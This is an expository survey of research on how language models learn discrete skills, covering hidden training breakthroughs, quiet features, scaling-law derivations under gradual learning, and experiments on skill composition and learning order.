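If skills appear suddenly but at different times, splitting the average loss into parts should reveal the sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split it both by token and by direction in parameter space. A training step changes all the parameters together, but one can split the change into components, just as a diagonal walk has a northward and an eastward part. For each token and each direction, they multiplied the distance the parameters had moved by the slope of that token's loss in that direction, and added a correction for curvature. Adding up the results over training gives a curve that shows how much movement in that direction reduced that token's loss.

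There are endless possible directions, so the method, called POLCA, uses those in which the overall loss curved most sharply at successive points in training. It then groups tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes. Each skill it finds is a group of data linked to a direction in the parameters.

They first trained a transformer with three layers and 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on 5,000 answer tokens every 20 steps. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the position of the digit in the answer and did not reveal carrying, the step of adding a one from the previous column. Only 51 per cent of the tokens in the group with the largest share of carries involved one, and about 45 per cent of random sums carry a one from the units column. With POLCA, 97 per cent of the tokens in the best group involved a carry,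 compared with 79 per cent for an older method that assigns changes in loss to individual parameters.

The loss curve levelled off at around step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues use "hidden breakthroughs" for groups whose learning accelerated most after that point. These made up 36 per cent of the POLCA groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

In the same analysis of a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some changes helped one group but hurt another. One such change improved predictions for noun phrases that rename the previous noun and worsened them for similar phrases in lists.

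Kangaslahti and colleagues concluded that a breakthrough points to a naturally discrete concept, which the model either knows or doesn't, with little in between. Their measurements support a weaker claim. They define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, and a gradual curve has such a moment too. Late breakthroughs therefore show that the model learned different things at different times, but not that it learned any of them abruptly. The researchers also dropped tokens whose loss rose along a given direction, which removed nearly half of the addition tokens on average, and the 97 per cent figure comes from the best group. Still, the carrying result is a clear case of a skill that a token's total loss hides. Whether the same would happen in large models is unknown, because the method needs frequent snapshots of training and a lot of computation.

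### Progress before the drop

Conversely, a network may make steady progress that its loss doesn't show. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained separate transformers on each of ten problems with known algorithms, including binary addition, binary multiplication and searching a set of connected points. For each amount of computation, they tried many combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate, and kept the run with the lowest loss on 1,000 new examples.

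On six of the ten problems, the loss improved slowly or barely at all over a wide range of budgets, then fell steeply. On four of these six, including addition, it was roughly constant before it dropped to nearly zero. The other four of the ten problems, all involving graphs, showed two clear phases only when model size stayed fixed and the amount of data varied. The scoring argument can't explain these drops, because it depends on the loss improving smoothly.

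Naidu and colleagues then looked for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would need, such as the carry bit in binary addition. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a value off the network's internal state, on 10,000 examples and compared it with a probe on a network with random parameters. The probes could detect carries for the early positions of the answer before the loss dropped. Some intermediate results in multiplication, graph search and a problem about sums of consecutive numbers also appeared early. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features.

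To check whether networks use these features, they edited the internal state to remove the direction the probe had found. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In graph search, removing the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13, compared with 0.005 for a random direction. Removing another quiet feature, the next bit of the first number, had no effect in 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition.

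The evidence that the early features lead to the later success is less direct. The networks in the addition tests had already mastered the task, so removing a feature shows that the finished network needs it, but does not show that the feature developed from the early version. Many quiet features also became harder to detect after the loss dropped, which may mean that the networks replaced them.

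Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all or nothing. A network with only some of the necessary parts still gets the output wrong, so its loss barely improves until it has the rest. A skill could therefore appear suddenly in behaviour while its mechanism develops gradually. The derivation of the scaling law needs only the sudden change in behaviour, since the law is about loss. However, Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module, and the gradual assembly of parts counts against that definition.

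Partial knowledge helps more in predicting ordinary text. A model that can tell that the next word is a French city, but not which one, has a much lower loss than one that cannot narrow down the next word.

### What partial learning does to the prediction

One can work out what would happen to the scaling law if skills improved gradually. Let f(u) be the share of a skill's removable loss that remains after the network has seen u examples that use the skill, so that f(0) = 1. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_k examples for skill k. Leaving out a constant factor, the total is

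excess loss ≈ Σ p_k f(D·p_k).

This assumes that every skill follows the same curve and that only the number of relevant examples matters. Now write the use frequency as p_k = c·k^(−(α+1)), with c = 1/ζ(α+1), replace the sum with an integral over k, and change the variable to u = D·p_k. Since p_k = u/D and k = (cD/u)^(1/(α+1)), the result is

excess loss ≈ [c^(1/(α+1)) / (α+1)] · D^(−α/(α+1)) · ∫ u^(−1/(α+1)) f(u) du,

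where u runs from 0 to cD.

The learning curve f appears only inside the integral. If the integral approaches a finite value as the dataset grows, it contributes only a constant factor, and the excess loss falls with the exponent α/(α+1), whatever the shape of f. More data moves every skill further along the same curve, changing only which skills are at which stage.

Suppose f falls as u^(−β) when u is large. The integrand then falls as u^(−1/(α+1)−β), so the integral stays finite only if β is greater than α/(α+1). If β is smaller, the integral grows as D^(α/(α+1)−β). Multiplying this by D^(−α/(α+1)) leaves D^(−β), so the total loss falls at the same rate as the loss on a single skill.

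With α = 1, the dividing line is at β = 0.5:

| How the loss on one skill falls with u relevant examples | Total excess loss | Increase in data that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero at a threshold (Michaud and colleagues) | D^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| Exponentially, as e^(−u) (Hutter) | D^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| As u^(−0.8) | D^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| As u^(−0.5) | D^(−0.5) · ln D | Somewhat more than 4 times |
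| As u^(−0.3) | D^(−0.3) | 10 times |

These are the limits for large datasets. When β = 0.3, the network never fully learns even its most common skills, and their remaining errors make up most of the excess loss. In the limit, the most used skill alone accounts for about a third of it. If skills were all or nothing, that skill would account for none, because the network would have learned it long before and only unlearned skills would add to the excess loss.

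Therefore, even a smooth total loss with exactly the predicted exponent can't show that skills are discrete. The assumption that skills are all or nothing still matters for interpreting measurements. Someone who measured D^(−0.3) and made that assumption would infer an α of 0.43 instead of 1 and greatly overestimate how much of the text depends on rare skills. A more direct test would be to follow one very common skill through training and see whether the loss on it disappears or keeps shrinking slowly.

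### One smooth function or many

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the scaling exponent for a network that approximates one smooth function. It depends on d, the number of independent directions along which the data vary, which they call the intrinsic dimension. The network divides this space into small cells. Cells with sides of length s number about s^(−d), so the number of parameters N is proportional to s^(−d). If the network fits a straight-line approximation within each cell, its error there is proportional to s². The excess loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s^4, or

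excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

The parameter exponent α_N is then 4/d. Halving the side length of the cells divides the excess loss by 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters. When d is large, 2^d is so large that the loss could follow the same smooth curve over any range of model sizes anyone could afford to train.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The intrinsic dimension they estimated from the trained networks' internal states closely matched 4/α_N. For language models the match was poor. Earlier work had measured an exponent of 0.076, which implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Ninety dimensions would give an exponent of only 0.044. Their theory allows this because it treats 4/d as a minimum that a function with a simple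 structure can exceed. However, their method of measuring dimension is less reliable above about 20 dimensions and usually gives too low a number, so the true mismatch may be larger.

One of their experiments brings the two theories closer together. They built a target by adding a function of three inputs to a separate function of six inputs. The exponent for the sum matched that of the six-input function alone, the harder of the two to approximate. Here, too, the part whose error falls most slowly determines the overall rate. The smooth account is thus compatible with separate abilities, provided that each improves gradually. But it doesn't by itself predict sudden changes, so under this account emergence has to come from scoring. Induction heads and the abrupt drops in loss on binary addition are also hard for it to explain.

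In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) derives both accounts from one model of the data. He represents the possible inputs as points on a grid and connects two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. Each cluster of connected points is a skill identified by data, meaning one rule that covers a certain set of inputs. Brill assumes that the connections are random because the way a learner encodes its inputs has nothing to do with the structure of the world. He can therefore use percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points join up.

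The result depends on the proportion of neighbours that are connected. Above a critical value, one giant cluster dominates, and the network has a single function to approximate, as Sharma and Kaplan assume. At the critical value, clusters come in all sizes. When the data have many dimensions, the size of the k-th largest is proportional to k^(−2), which is the power law that Michaud and colleagues had to assume, with α = 1. Below the critical value, the same pattern holds but without the very large clusters.

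The network still learns each cluster gradually, and the remaining loss on a cluster falls as a power, β, of the resources spent on it. Brill calculates that the clusters have an intrinsic dimension of 4, which gives β = 1 for networks that fit straight-line pieces and β = 0.5 for learners that fit constant ones. With α = 1, the threshold for data is again α/(α+1) = 0.5, so a network that fits straight-line pieces should follow the exponent for discrete skills. The threshold for parameters is α, because a model can shift capacity to wherever it reduces the loss most, whereas the text determines how many examples each skill gets. The same network's β equals this threshold, so partial learning can affect the parameter exponent while leaving the data exponent unchanged.

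Brill tested these formulas on simulated clusters, and they matched the results across 50 random datasets. He used a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the value of the closest known point, and told it which cluster each point belonged to. The test confirms his arithmetic but doesn't show that a neural network would find the clusters. For language, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5, higher than the 0.28 that Google DeepMind reported for its Chinchilla models and the 0.37 that a later reanalysis found. Brill interprets the gap as a sign that more efficient learning is possible. It could equally mean that language doesn't have this structure, since the theory doesn't require real data to be near the critical value. He argues only that data near that value are the most worthwhile to learn from, because data far below it are close to random and data far above it are very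 inefficient to learn.

Brill's model allows another interpretation of the Pythia results, because in it a network learns many clusters in parallel and improves on each one gradually. Performance on a cluster can jump at the size where the network first devotes capacity to it, but the jump may be too small to notice. A token that depends on only one skill could therefore have a smooth loss curve, so the shape of the curve does not reliably show how many skills a token depends on.

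## When one prediction needs several skills at once

To continue the sentence "The capital of the country where Pablo Picasso was born is", a model has to connect two facts: Picasso was born in Spain, and the capital of Spain is Madrid. Michaud and colleagues left such cases out of their derivation, although their own results suggest that most tokens in real text depend on several skills. How much this omission matters depends on whether each skill helps a little or all of them are required.

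### Skills that each help a little

To predict "cup" after "He poured the coffee into a", a language model can use grammar, which makes a noun or an adjective likely, and knowledge about coffee, which makes "cup" or "mug" likely. Suppose the grammar skill doubles the probability of "cup" and the knowledge multiplies it by ten, whether or not the model has the other skill. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the two skills reduce it by 0.7 and 2.3 nats separately, and by 3.0 nats together.

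The derivation barely changes in this case. If skill k helps on a fraction q_k of predictions and removes δ nats each time, a model with the first n skills has an excess loss of

δ · (q_(n+1) + q_(n+2) + …).

This holds however the skills overlap, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The fractions add up to the average number of skills per prediction instead of one, which raises the curve without changing its slope.

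Skills can raise a token's probability only until it reaches one. A token that starts at 1/64 gets there after six skills that each double its probability, so a seventh cannot raise it further. Overlap between skills also makes them harder to measure. Michaud and colleagues' gradient clustering put every token in a single cluster, which they called a likely unrealistic assumption. A skill that mostly supplements others could end up with a small cluster or none.

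### Skills that are all required

The Picasso question is different, because knowing only one of the facts is little help. Let R be the total use frequency of the skills a model still lacks, which falls as n^(−α). Suppose a task needs m skills, drawn independently according to their use frequency, and fails if any is missing. The model has each one with probability 1 − R, so its failure rate is

F = 1 − (1 − R)^m = mR − m(m−1)R²/2 + …

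When mR is small, only the first term matters, and F ≈ mR. The failure rate falls as n^(−α), as it does for a task that needs one skill, but it is m times higher. The exponents for parameters and data stay the same, because they depend only on how n grows with each resource.

Because of the higher constant, a model must cut R tenfold to fail as rarely on a ten-skill task as it did on a one-skill task. With α = 0.5, it must learn 100 times as many skills, which takes 100 times the parameters or 1,000 times the data.

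For most of that range, almost nothing seems to happen:

| Share of use not yet learned (R) | Skills learned, at α = 0.5 | Success on a one-skill task | Success on a ten-skill task | Slope of the ten-skill failure curve, as a share of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 1 per cent |
| 0.1 | about 60 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 59 per cent |
| 0.01 | about 5,900 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 96 per cent |

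At R = 0.5, a model would probably score zero on a test of 100 ten-skill questions. An exponent estimated from models of that size would be close to zero, even though the models were steadily acquiring the skills the task needs. Schaeffer and colleagues' scoring argument uses the same arithmetic, but here the task, not the scoring, requires getting everything right. If the model has to produce a single token and gains nothing from an incomplete set of skills, its loss on that token is at first as flat as its accuracy.

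The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It can draw the same skill more than once, so a ten-skill task typically relies on fewer than ten different skills. A task that needed ten different skills would tend to include more of the rare ones. The calculation also fixes m. If m varies, the failure rate is roughly R times the average m, unless tasks that need very many skills are so common that the average is infinite. In that case, the exponent would fall below α.

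The order of learning is less robust than the exponent. With independent draws, learning skill k raises the success rate by about m·p_k·(1−R)^(m−1). The factor multiplying p_k is the same for every missing skill, so the most used one is still the best to learn next. But for ten-skill tasks this factor is 0.02 at R = 0.5 and 9.1 at R = 0.01, so learning the same skill raises the success rate over 450 times as much for a model at R = 0.01.

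If predictions need particular combinations of skills, there may not even be a single order in which larger networks add skills. Suppose that 30 per cent of predictions need both skill A and skill B, 20 per cent need only skill C, and the rest need none of them. The additive skill model would rank C last, because A and B are each used in 30 per cent of predictions. But a network with room for one skill does best with C, because neither A nor B improves any predictions on its own. A network with room for two does best with A and B, so it lacks the skill that the smaller network has.

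A network that always picked the skill with the largest immediate benefit would learn C and then stall, unless A or B alone helped it predict some text. We also can't forecast when a network will learn a skill from how often that skill is used, because when A becomes useful depends on when the network learns B.

### Competence on combinations

Contrary to Michaud and colleagues, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that nearly all text needs several skills at once. They divide text into pieces between a paragraph and a few pages long. In their model, an unknown process draws k skills at random for each piece and writes something that a reader can understand only by using all of them. In one of their examples, borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, city councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence.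 Working out who "they" are takes a grasp of pronouns, cause and effect, and what councils and demonstrations are like.

The theory measures understanding with multiple-choice questions added to the text at test time. A model's competence on a skill is the share of pieces of text involving that skill on which it answers correctly. Competence can take any value between 0 and 1, so the theory doesn't require skills to be all-or-nothing. Competence on several skills together is defined the same way, using pieces that involve all of them.

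Suppose a model fails on a fraction θ of all pieces. It's tempting to conclude that it also fails on a fraction θ of the pieces for each skill, but its failures could be concentrated. A model that can't handle irony will fail mostly on ironic text. Arora and Goyal therefore let the failures fall anywhere, even in the worst possible places, and rely on the random mixing of skills. Each failed piece involves k random skills, so a small set of failures can't involve a large number of skills much more often than average. Rearranged, their condition is

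k · D(βf ‖ f) > H(θ)/θ,

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1−θ) log(1−θ), and D(x ‖ f) = x log(x/f) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−f)) measures how far apart the probabilities x and f are. When the condition holds, all but a fraction f of skills have a failure rate of at most βθ.

If a model fails on 10 per cent of pieces and each piece uses four skills, the condition guarantees that at least 80 per cent of skills have a failure rate below about 40 per cent. That limit falls to 31 per cent with eight skills per piece and 24 per cent with sixteen. With only two, the guarantee is useless. Arora and Goyal infer that complex text should teach more than simple text at the same loss. This prediction matches experts' intuition, but Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had tested it.

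Joining k′ random pieces into one long piece extends the result to combinations of skills. The long piece counts as a failure if the model fails on any part, so long pieces fail about k′ times as often, but each contains k random sets of k′ skills. If the model's loss then falls by a factor of k′, the long pieces fail as often as the short ones did before, and the guarantee for single skills now applies to sets of k′ skills. This follows the relation F ≈ mR, in which a task with m requirements fails about m times as often, so the error has to fall by a factor of m to keep the failure rate the same.

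Arora and Goyal combine this with the Chinchilla scaling law, under which scaling up tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. A model with a given competence on single skills should then be at least as competent on pairs after one tenfold increase, on sets of four after two, and on sets of eight after three. In their illustration, a model masters 10,000 single skills with 10 billion training tokens, and most sets of eight with 10 trillion. There are about 10^32 such sets, so the model can have seen only a tiny fraction of them. Their abstract says competence on combinations emerges at "very similar scaling" to competence on single skills. That understates a thousandfold increase, though the increase is very small compared with what learning each set from its own examples would require.

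The theory depends on strong assumptions. It takes the power law for the loss as given, so it can't replace the additive skill model as an explanation of that law. It also assumes that a model's error on the questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss. In support, Arora and Goyal prove that suitable questions exist, but these are artificial. The model must choose which of two lists contains the next word, and for an excess loss of ε nats its error is at most √(2ε), which is 20 per cent at ε = 0.02.

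The most important assumption here is that skills mix randomly, but real text mixes them selectively. Tax law often appears with arithmetic and rarely with rhyme. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news, science and code, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each. It also doesn't distinguish between ways of combining skills. A paragraph that contains a metaphor and a syllogism counts as a combination, and so does a calculation that uses the result of one operation as the input to the next.

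Later theories of this kind make different assumptions. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) assumes that a model learns each skill independently with the same probability. It links learned skills that appear in the same text and analyzes when these links join a large share of them into one network. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) arranges skills in layers, where advanced skills have prerequisites. In that theory, a model can combine skills only after it has trained on enough texts in which pairs of them occur together. Arora and Goyal's theory has no such threshold and assumes that the text already mixes skills.

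### Tests on combined tasks

In an early controlled experiment, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on 5,000 pictures of simple objects. Each object was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. A training set with only four of the eight kinds of object can show each property changing: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The researchers then asked the models for kinds that were missing from the training set, such as a small blue triangle.

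In one study of image generation, the ability to produce new combinations of properties appeared suddenly, and sooner for objects more similar to the training examples. The study attributed the jump to the success rates for each property multiplying together, because an image is correct only if every property is.

The accuracy measure accounts for some of this. Okawa and colleagues trained one classifier per property and defined accuracy as the product of the three classifiers' probabilities, so a multiplicative rise was built into the score. But the models also learned to alter each property separately and combine the changes correctly in new objects, which the score did not guarantee. Combinations involving rarer concepts took considerably more training, and fine-tuning on further examples was generally not enough to add a missing ability. They warn against transferring the results directly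 to large models.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which Arora and Goyal co-wrote, attempted to test their claim about combinations in language models. The evaluator picks k skills at random from a list of N and asks the model for a text that uses all of them. The number of possible subsets grows roughly as N^k, so the training data can't contain an example of each one. A list of 100 skills has about 75 million subsets of five. Yu and colleagues considered GPT-4's performance at k = 5 reasonable and calculated that the model was probably combining skills in ways it hadn't seen in training.

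*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) went further by fine-tuning models on texts that combined one, two or three skills, then testing them on combinations of up to five, including skills absent from the fine-tuning data. According to a later summary by Berthon and colleagues, the training improved the models' ability to combine even the absent skills. Zhao and colleagues also tested on the full list of skills, because they suspected that two rhetorical skills or two logical ones might be easier to combine than one of each. If so, the difficulty of a combination depends on more than the difficulty of each skill, which the formula (1−R)^m does not account for.

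A text can pass both tests even if the skills merely appear side by side in it. The Picasso question requires the answer to one question as input to another, but models may not always answer it that way. According to *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick found in *How do language models compose functions?* (2025) that models compute such two-step functions either through the intermediate value or without it.

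A model that goes from "Picasso" straight to "Madrid" needs only one memorized association, so the number of skills behind a prediction depends partly on the model. A model that can also work out the answer in several steps fails only when both routes fail. If each route's failure rate falls as n^(−α) and the failures are independent, the model's failure rate falls as n^(−2α). The direct route would help mostly on common questions, because a model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to a question that people rarely ask.

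### Skills that models learned separately

A model usually learns all its skills from the same text, so if it can combine two of them, that could be because it was trained on examples that needed both. Two papers from 2026 avoid this problem by adding skills to a model one at a time.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (*Skill Neologisms*, 2026) first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits, reversing them or adding 1 to each. They trained it on examples that chained up to three operations, and held back a quarter of the possible three-operation combinations. We can use the results on those combinations to test the conjunction formula, which predicts that accuracy on three operations is the cube of the accuracy on one.

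On strings of four digits, the model got single operations right 99.1 per cent of the time. The formula therefore predicts 97 per cent accuracy on combinations of three, and the model scored 97 per cent on the combinations it hadn't seen. At eight digits the formula predicts 79 per cent and the model scored 74, and at nine digits it predicts 59 per cent and the model scored 58. The match was worse at five digits, where the formula predicts 93 per cent and the model scored 84. The check is rough because these figures are averages over operations of unequal difficulty, but skills that the model had learned together behaved much as the formula predicts.

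Berthon and colleagues then froze the model's weights and taught it two new skills: moving the last digit to the front, and replacing odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. For each skill, they added 20 tokens to the vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those tokens inside the model. The 100,000 training examples for each skill combined it with up to two of the seven known operations, always leaving one out.

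Average accuracy with the left-out operation was 85 per cent for the odd-even skill and 72 per cent for the shifting skill. When the skills were trained only separately, these figures were 36 and 46 per cent. After this separate training, the model scored 99 per cent on the odd-even skill when it was paired with an operation that leaves the string unchanged, so it had evidently learned the skill, but it scored zero when the skill was paired with adding or subtracting 1. The model needed practice with some combinations before it could use the skill in others.

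The two new skills never appeared together in training. When the researchers put both sets of tokens in one prompt, the model outperformed, at every string length, a version without the tokens that saw up to 100 worked examples of each skill. They concluded that independently trained skills can be combined without further training. A Skill-Mix test on Llama-3.2-3B supported this. The model learned two forms of argument, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism, from 300 examples each, and used both in the same text with high accuracy, according to GPT-5, which graded 50 attempts.

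*When Skills Fail to Compose* reaches a much less favourable conclusion with almost the same method. It tests six skills for manipulating digits on four models and 27 ordered pairs of skills, again with 20 trained tokens per skill. For example, one skill turns 26647378 into 66473782 by moving the first digit to the end, and the next swaps neighbouring digits to give 66747328. The model had to give the final answer either in one call, with both skills in the prompt, or in two calls, with the first call's output as the second's input. If the skills were independent, the accuracy in one call would be the product of their separate accuracies.

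| Model | Product of the separate accuracies | Accuracy in one call | Accuracy in two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 1.1% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100% | 3.1% | 100% |

The two-call figures come from a subset of the inputs, on which the one-call results were slightly lower than on the full set. The larger Qwen model's averages include one skill that it failed to learn in one of three training runs.

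These models had both skills that the conjunction formula requires and still failed. Most of their wrong answers matched neither operation applied alone, so they weren't just dropping one of the operations. The two-call results show that the second skill could handle the output of the first. Splitting the work over two calls, like writing out intermediate steps, replaces one prediction that needs two skills with two that need one each.

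### Why the two results differ

The measurements agree better than the conclusions drawn from them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports a rerun of Berthon and colleagues' digit test on the model they had released, which reached accuracies of 49, 27 and 48 per cent in three training runs. The original curve, read off the published plot, fell from about 57 per cent for two digits to about 21 per cent for eight, with a mean of about 33 per cent. Berthon and colleagues counted this as a success because it beat prompting with worked examples, but it would count as a failure compared with the product of the accuracies on the separate skills.

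The original test also included a favourable pair of skills, shifting the digits and applying the odd-even skill, which give the same result in either order. That test pooled the two orders. In the rerun, accuracy was 13 to 14 per cent with the shift first and 44 to 90 per cent with the odd-even skill first. The odd-even-first order was the most accurate of all 27 pairs on each of the three Qwen models. String length also matters, and the main experiments in *When Skills Fail to Compose* use only eight-digit strings.

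The Skill-Mix result is harder to reconcile. One possible explanation is that neither skill needs the other's output, because a text can contain two arguments in separate sentences. But the same paper also tested skills that edit different fields of a record, such as a name and a total, where neither edit depends on the other. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still did much worse on all 18 such pairs in one call than in two.

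The way the skills were taught is a more likely cause. Berthon and colleagues trained their Skill-Mix tokens on texts that often included other skills, and their prompts contained a definition and an example of each skill. The record-editing skills were trained alongside only a do-nothing operation. When written instructions with worked examples replaced this training, 16 of the 18 pairs came within 10 percentage points of the two-call accuracy. No experiment has separately varied the mix of skills in training and the written definitions on the same task, so either could explain the difference.

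Training a digit skill alongside other operations helped it combine only with those particular partners. The new skills reached a median accuracy of 100 per cent in one call when combined with known operations from their training examples. The researchers then retrained each skill alongside some of the other new ones, and the median for those pairs rose to 98 per cent on the smallest Qwen model. The median fell to 13 per cent when they replaced a partner with another version of the same operation, trained separately and at least 90 per cent accurate alone. It was zero with operations left out of the retraining.

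This is a problem for any list of skills identified by behaviour, because two versions of "swap neighbouring digits" that pass the same test would be one entry, even though only one of them works with a given partner. Even without a partner, leaving 20 empty positions between a skill's tokens and its input made the skill's effect almost disappear in 63 of 66 cases. The researchers copied working internal states into failing runs and disabled selected components, but didn't find a common cause.

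Skills learned in ordinary training may still combine, despite these results. The added skills are short sequences of input vectors, fitted to a frozen network on artificial tasks, while ordinary training adjusts the whole network on text that constantly mixes skills. The seven original operations were trained in the ordinary way, and they combined about as well as the formula predicts. So the random mixing that Arora and Goyal assume may be necessary for skills to combine, as well as convenient for their proof.

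If skills couldn't combine at all without practice, every pair would need its own entry on the list. One can work out what that would do to the scaling law. Let a pair (j, k) have use frequency p_j·p_k. The number of pairs with j·k below X is about X ln X, and adding up the frequencies of the rest gives an excess loss that falls roughly as

n^(−α) · (ln n)^(α+1),

where n is now the number of pairs the model has learned. The exponent is still α in the limit, but far more learning is necessary. With α = 0.5, a model that combines its skills freely would solve 90 per cent of two-skill tasks after learning about 220 skills. A model that had to learn each pair would need about 5,800 pairs. At that point, the logarithm would also make the curve look flatter than it eventually becomes, with a slope of about 0.35 instead of 0.5.

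## Evidence that skills depend on earlier skills

Michaud and colleagues modelled quanta as independent of one another, so in their model the order in which a network learns them depends only on how often each is used. Long multiplication fits the model quite well, even though it relies on addition. Skills that help a network learn something else without being part of it are harder to fit, as are tasks that a network can do without the skills that seem necessary.

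### Two kinds of dependence

Some skills use other skills every time they run, a relation that can be termed call dependence. Long multiplication, for example, uses addition to combine its partial products. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) represents call dependence with a graph for each task. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second use needs the output of the first. A written solution goes through the nodes one at a time, so when several arrows lead into one node, the model has to retrieve results from earlier in the text.

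One skill can also make another easier to learn, even if the trained model doesn't need the first to perform the second. This is learning dependence. In the addition experiment by Chen and colleagues, practice with the tens digit made the ones digit easier to learn.

Call dependence has a consequence for use frequency. Every prediction that uses multiplication also uses addition, and ordinary sums use addition alone. If p_A is the use frequency of addition and p_M that of multiplication, then

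p_A ≥ p_M.

The same reasoning applies to every skill that always calls another, so a list of skills from most to least used puts each skill after the ones it always calls, apart from ties. A model that learns skills in this order learns prerequisites first without any rule about prerequisites.

The argument assumes that all skills are equally easy to learn. If addition took far more examples to learn than the other steps of multiplication, it would delay multiplication, no matter how often multiplication was needed to predict the text. The argument also assumes that the prerequisite is useful on its own. Suppose that addition helps on 3 predictions in a million, 2 of which also need multiplication. Until the model can multiply, addition improves only 1 prediction in a million, so the model would first learn a skill that helps on 1.5 in a million. It would still learn addition before multiplication,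 but it would learn both later than expected from their frequencies.

In learning dependence, one skill helps a model learn another, and the helpful skill can be rarer than the other or absent from the training text. If the helpful skill is rarer and both need the same number of examples, a model that learns skills in order of use frequency learns the helpful one too late for it to help. If the helpful skill is more common, the model learns the other skill sooner than its frequency predicts. The number of examples a skill needs then depends on what the model already knows, whereas the derivation of the scaling laws uses the same threshold τ for every skill. This affects forecasts of individual skills and could also affect the scaling exponents.

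Shortcuts also weaken the link with frequency. A model that answers the Picasso question directly can learn the answer before it learns where Picasso was born, and the direct association then counts as a separate skill on the list.

The additive skill model and a model with dependencies both predict that networks will usually learn addition before multiplication, so observing that order is weak evidence for a dependency. A better test is to remove examples of one skill from the training data and see whether this delays learning another.

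### The order in which ten models learned the same tasks

Liu and colleagues used existing models to test their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, a claim about a shared order of learning. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composite, made by chaining simple operations. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" into English and spells the result backwards, giving "olleh".

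They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) whose developers had published snapshots from training. They used about 20 snapshots of each model, all from within the first trillion training tokens, and counted a task as learned at the first snapshot where accuracy passed 80 per cent. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then changing letter case and forming plurals and "-ing" forms, and then translation. They mostly learned the harder and composite tasks last.

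The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 even between Amber, trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code.

The additive skill model can explain a shared learning order if skills have similar use frequencies in all the models' training text. The agreement between Amber and Crystal slightly weakens that explanation, since many of these skills presumably had different frequencies in the two models' training text. It suggests that some tasks are harder to learn. Separating the effects of frequency and difficulty would require an estimate of how often each skill helps in each model's training text, but Liu and colleagues measured only when models learned the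 tasks.

The agreement also depends on the definition of learning. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine of the models with other definitions, including relative ones that compare a model's accuracy with its own best accuracy on the task:

| When a task counts as learned | Mean rank correlation | Lowest correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
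| Accuracy passes 80% for three snapshots in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy reaches half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues argue that a relative threshold is misleading for weak models. A model whose accuracy peaks at 10 per cent reaches half of its best at 5 per cent, when it still can't do the task usefully. The objection is reasonable, but fixed thresholds can inflate the agreement between models' rankings. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned into one group at the end of its ranking, so those tasks are ranked the same for any two models that fail them. The high correlation therefore partly reflects which tasks are beyond models of this size, as well as the order in which they learn the rest.

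### Whether components come first

In 54 of 76 comparisons (71 per cent), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 it emerged before only one component, which Liu and colleagues call a weak inversion, and in 3 it emerged before both, a strong inversion. The 71 per cent is well above the one third expected if the three tasks emerged in random order with no ties.

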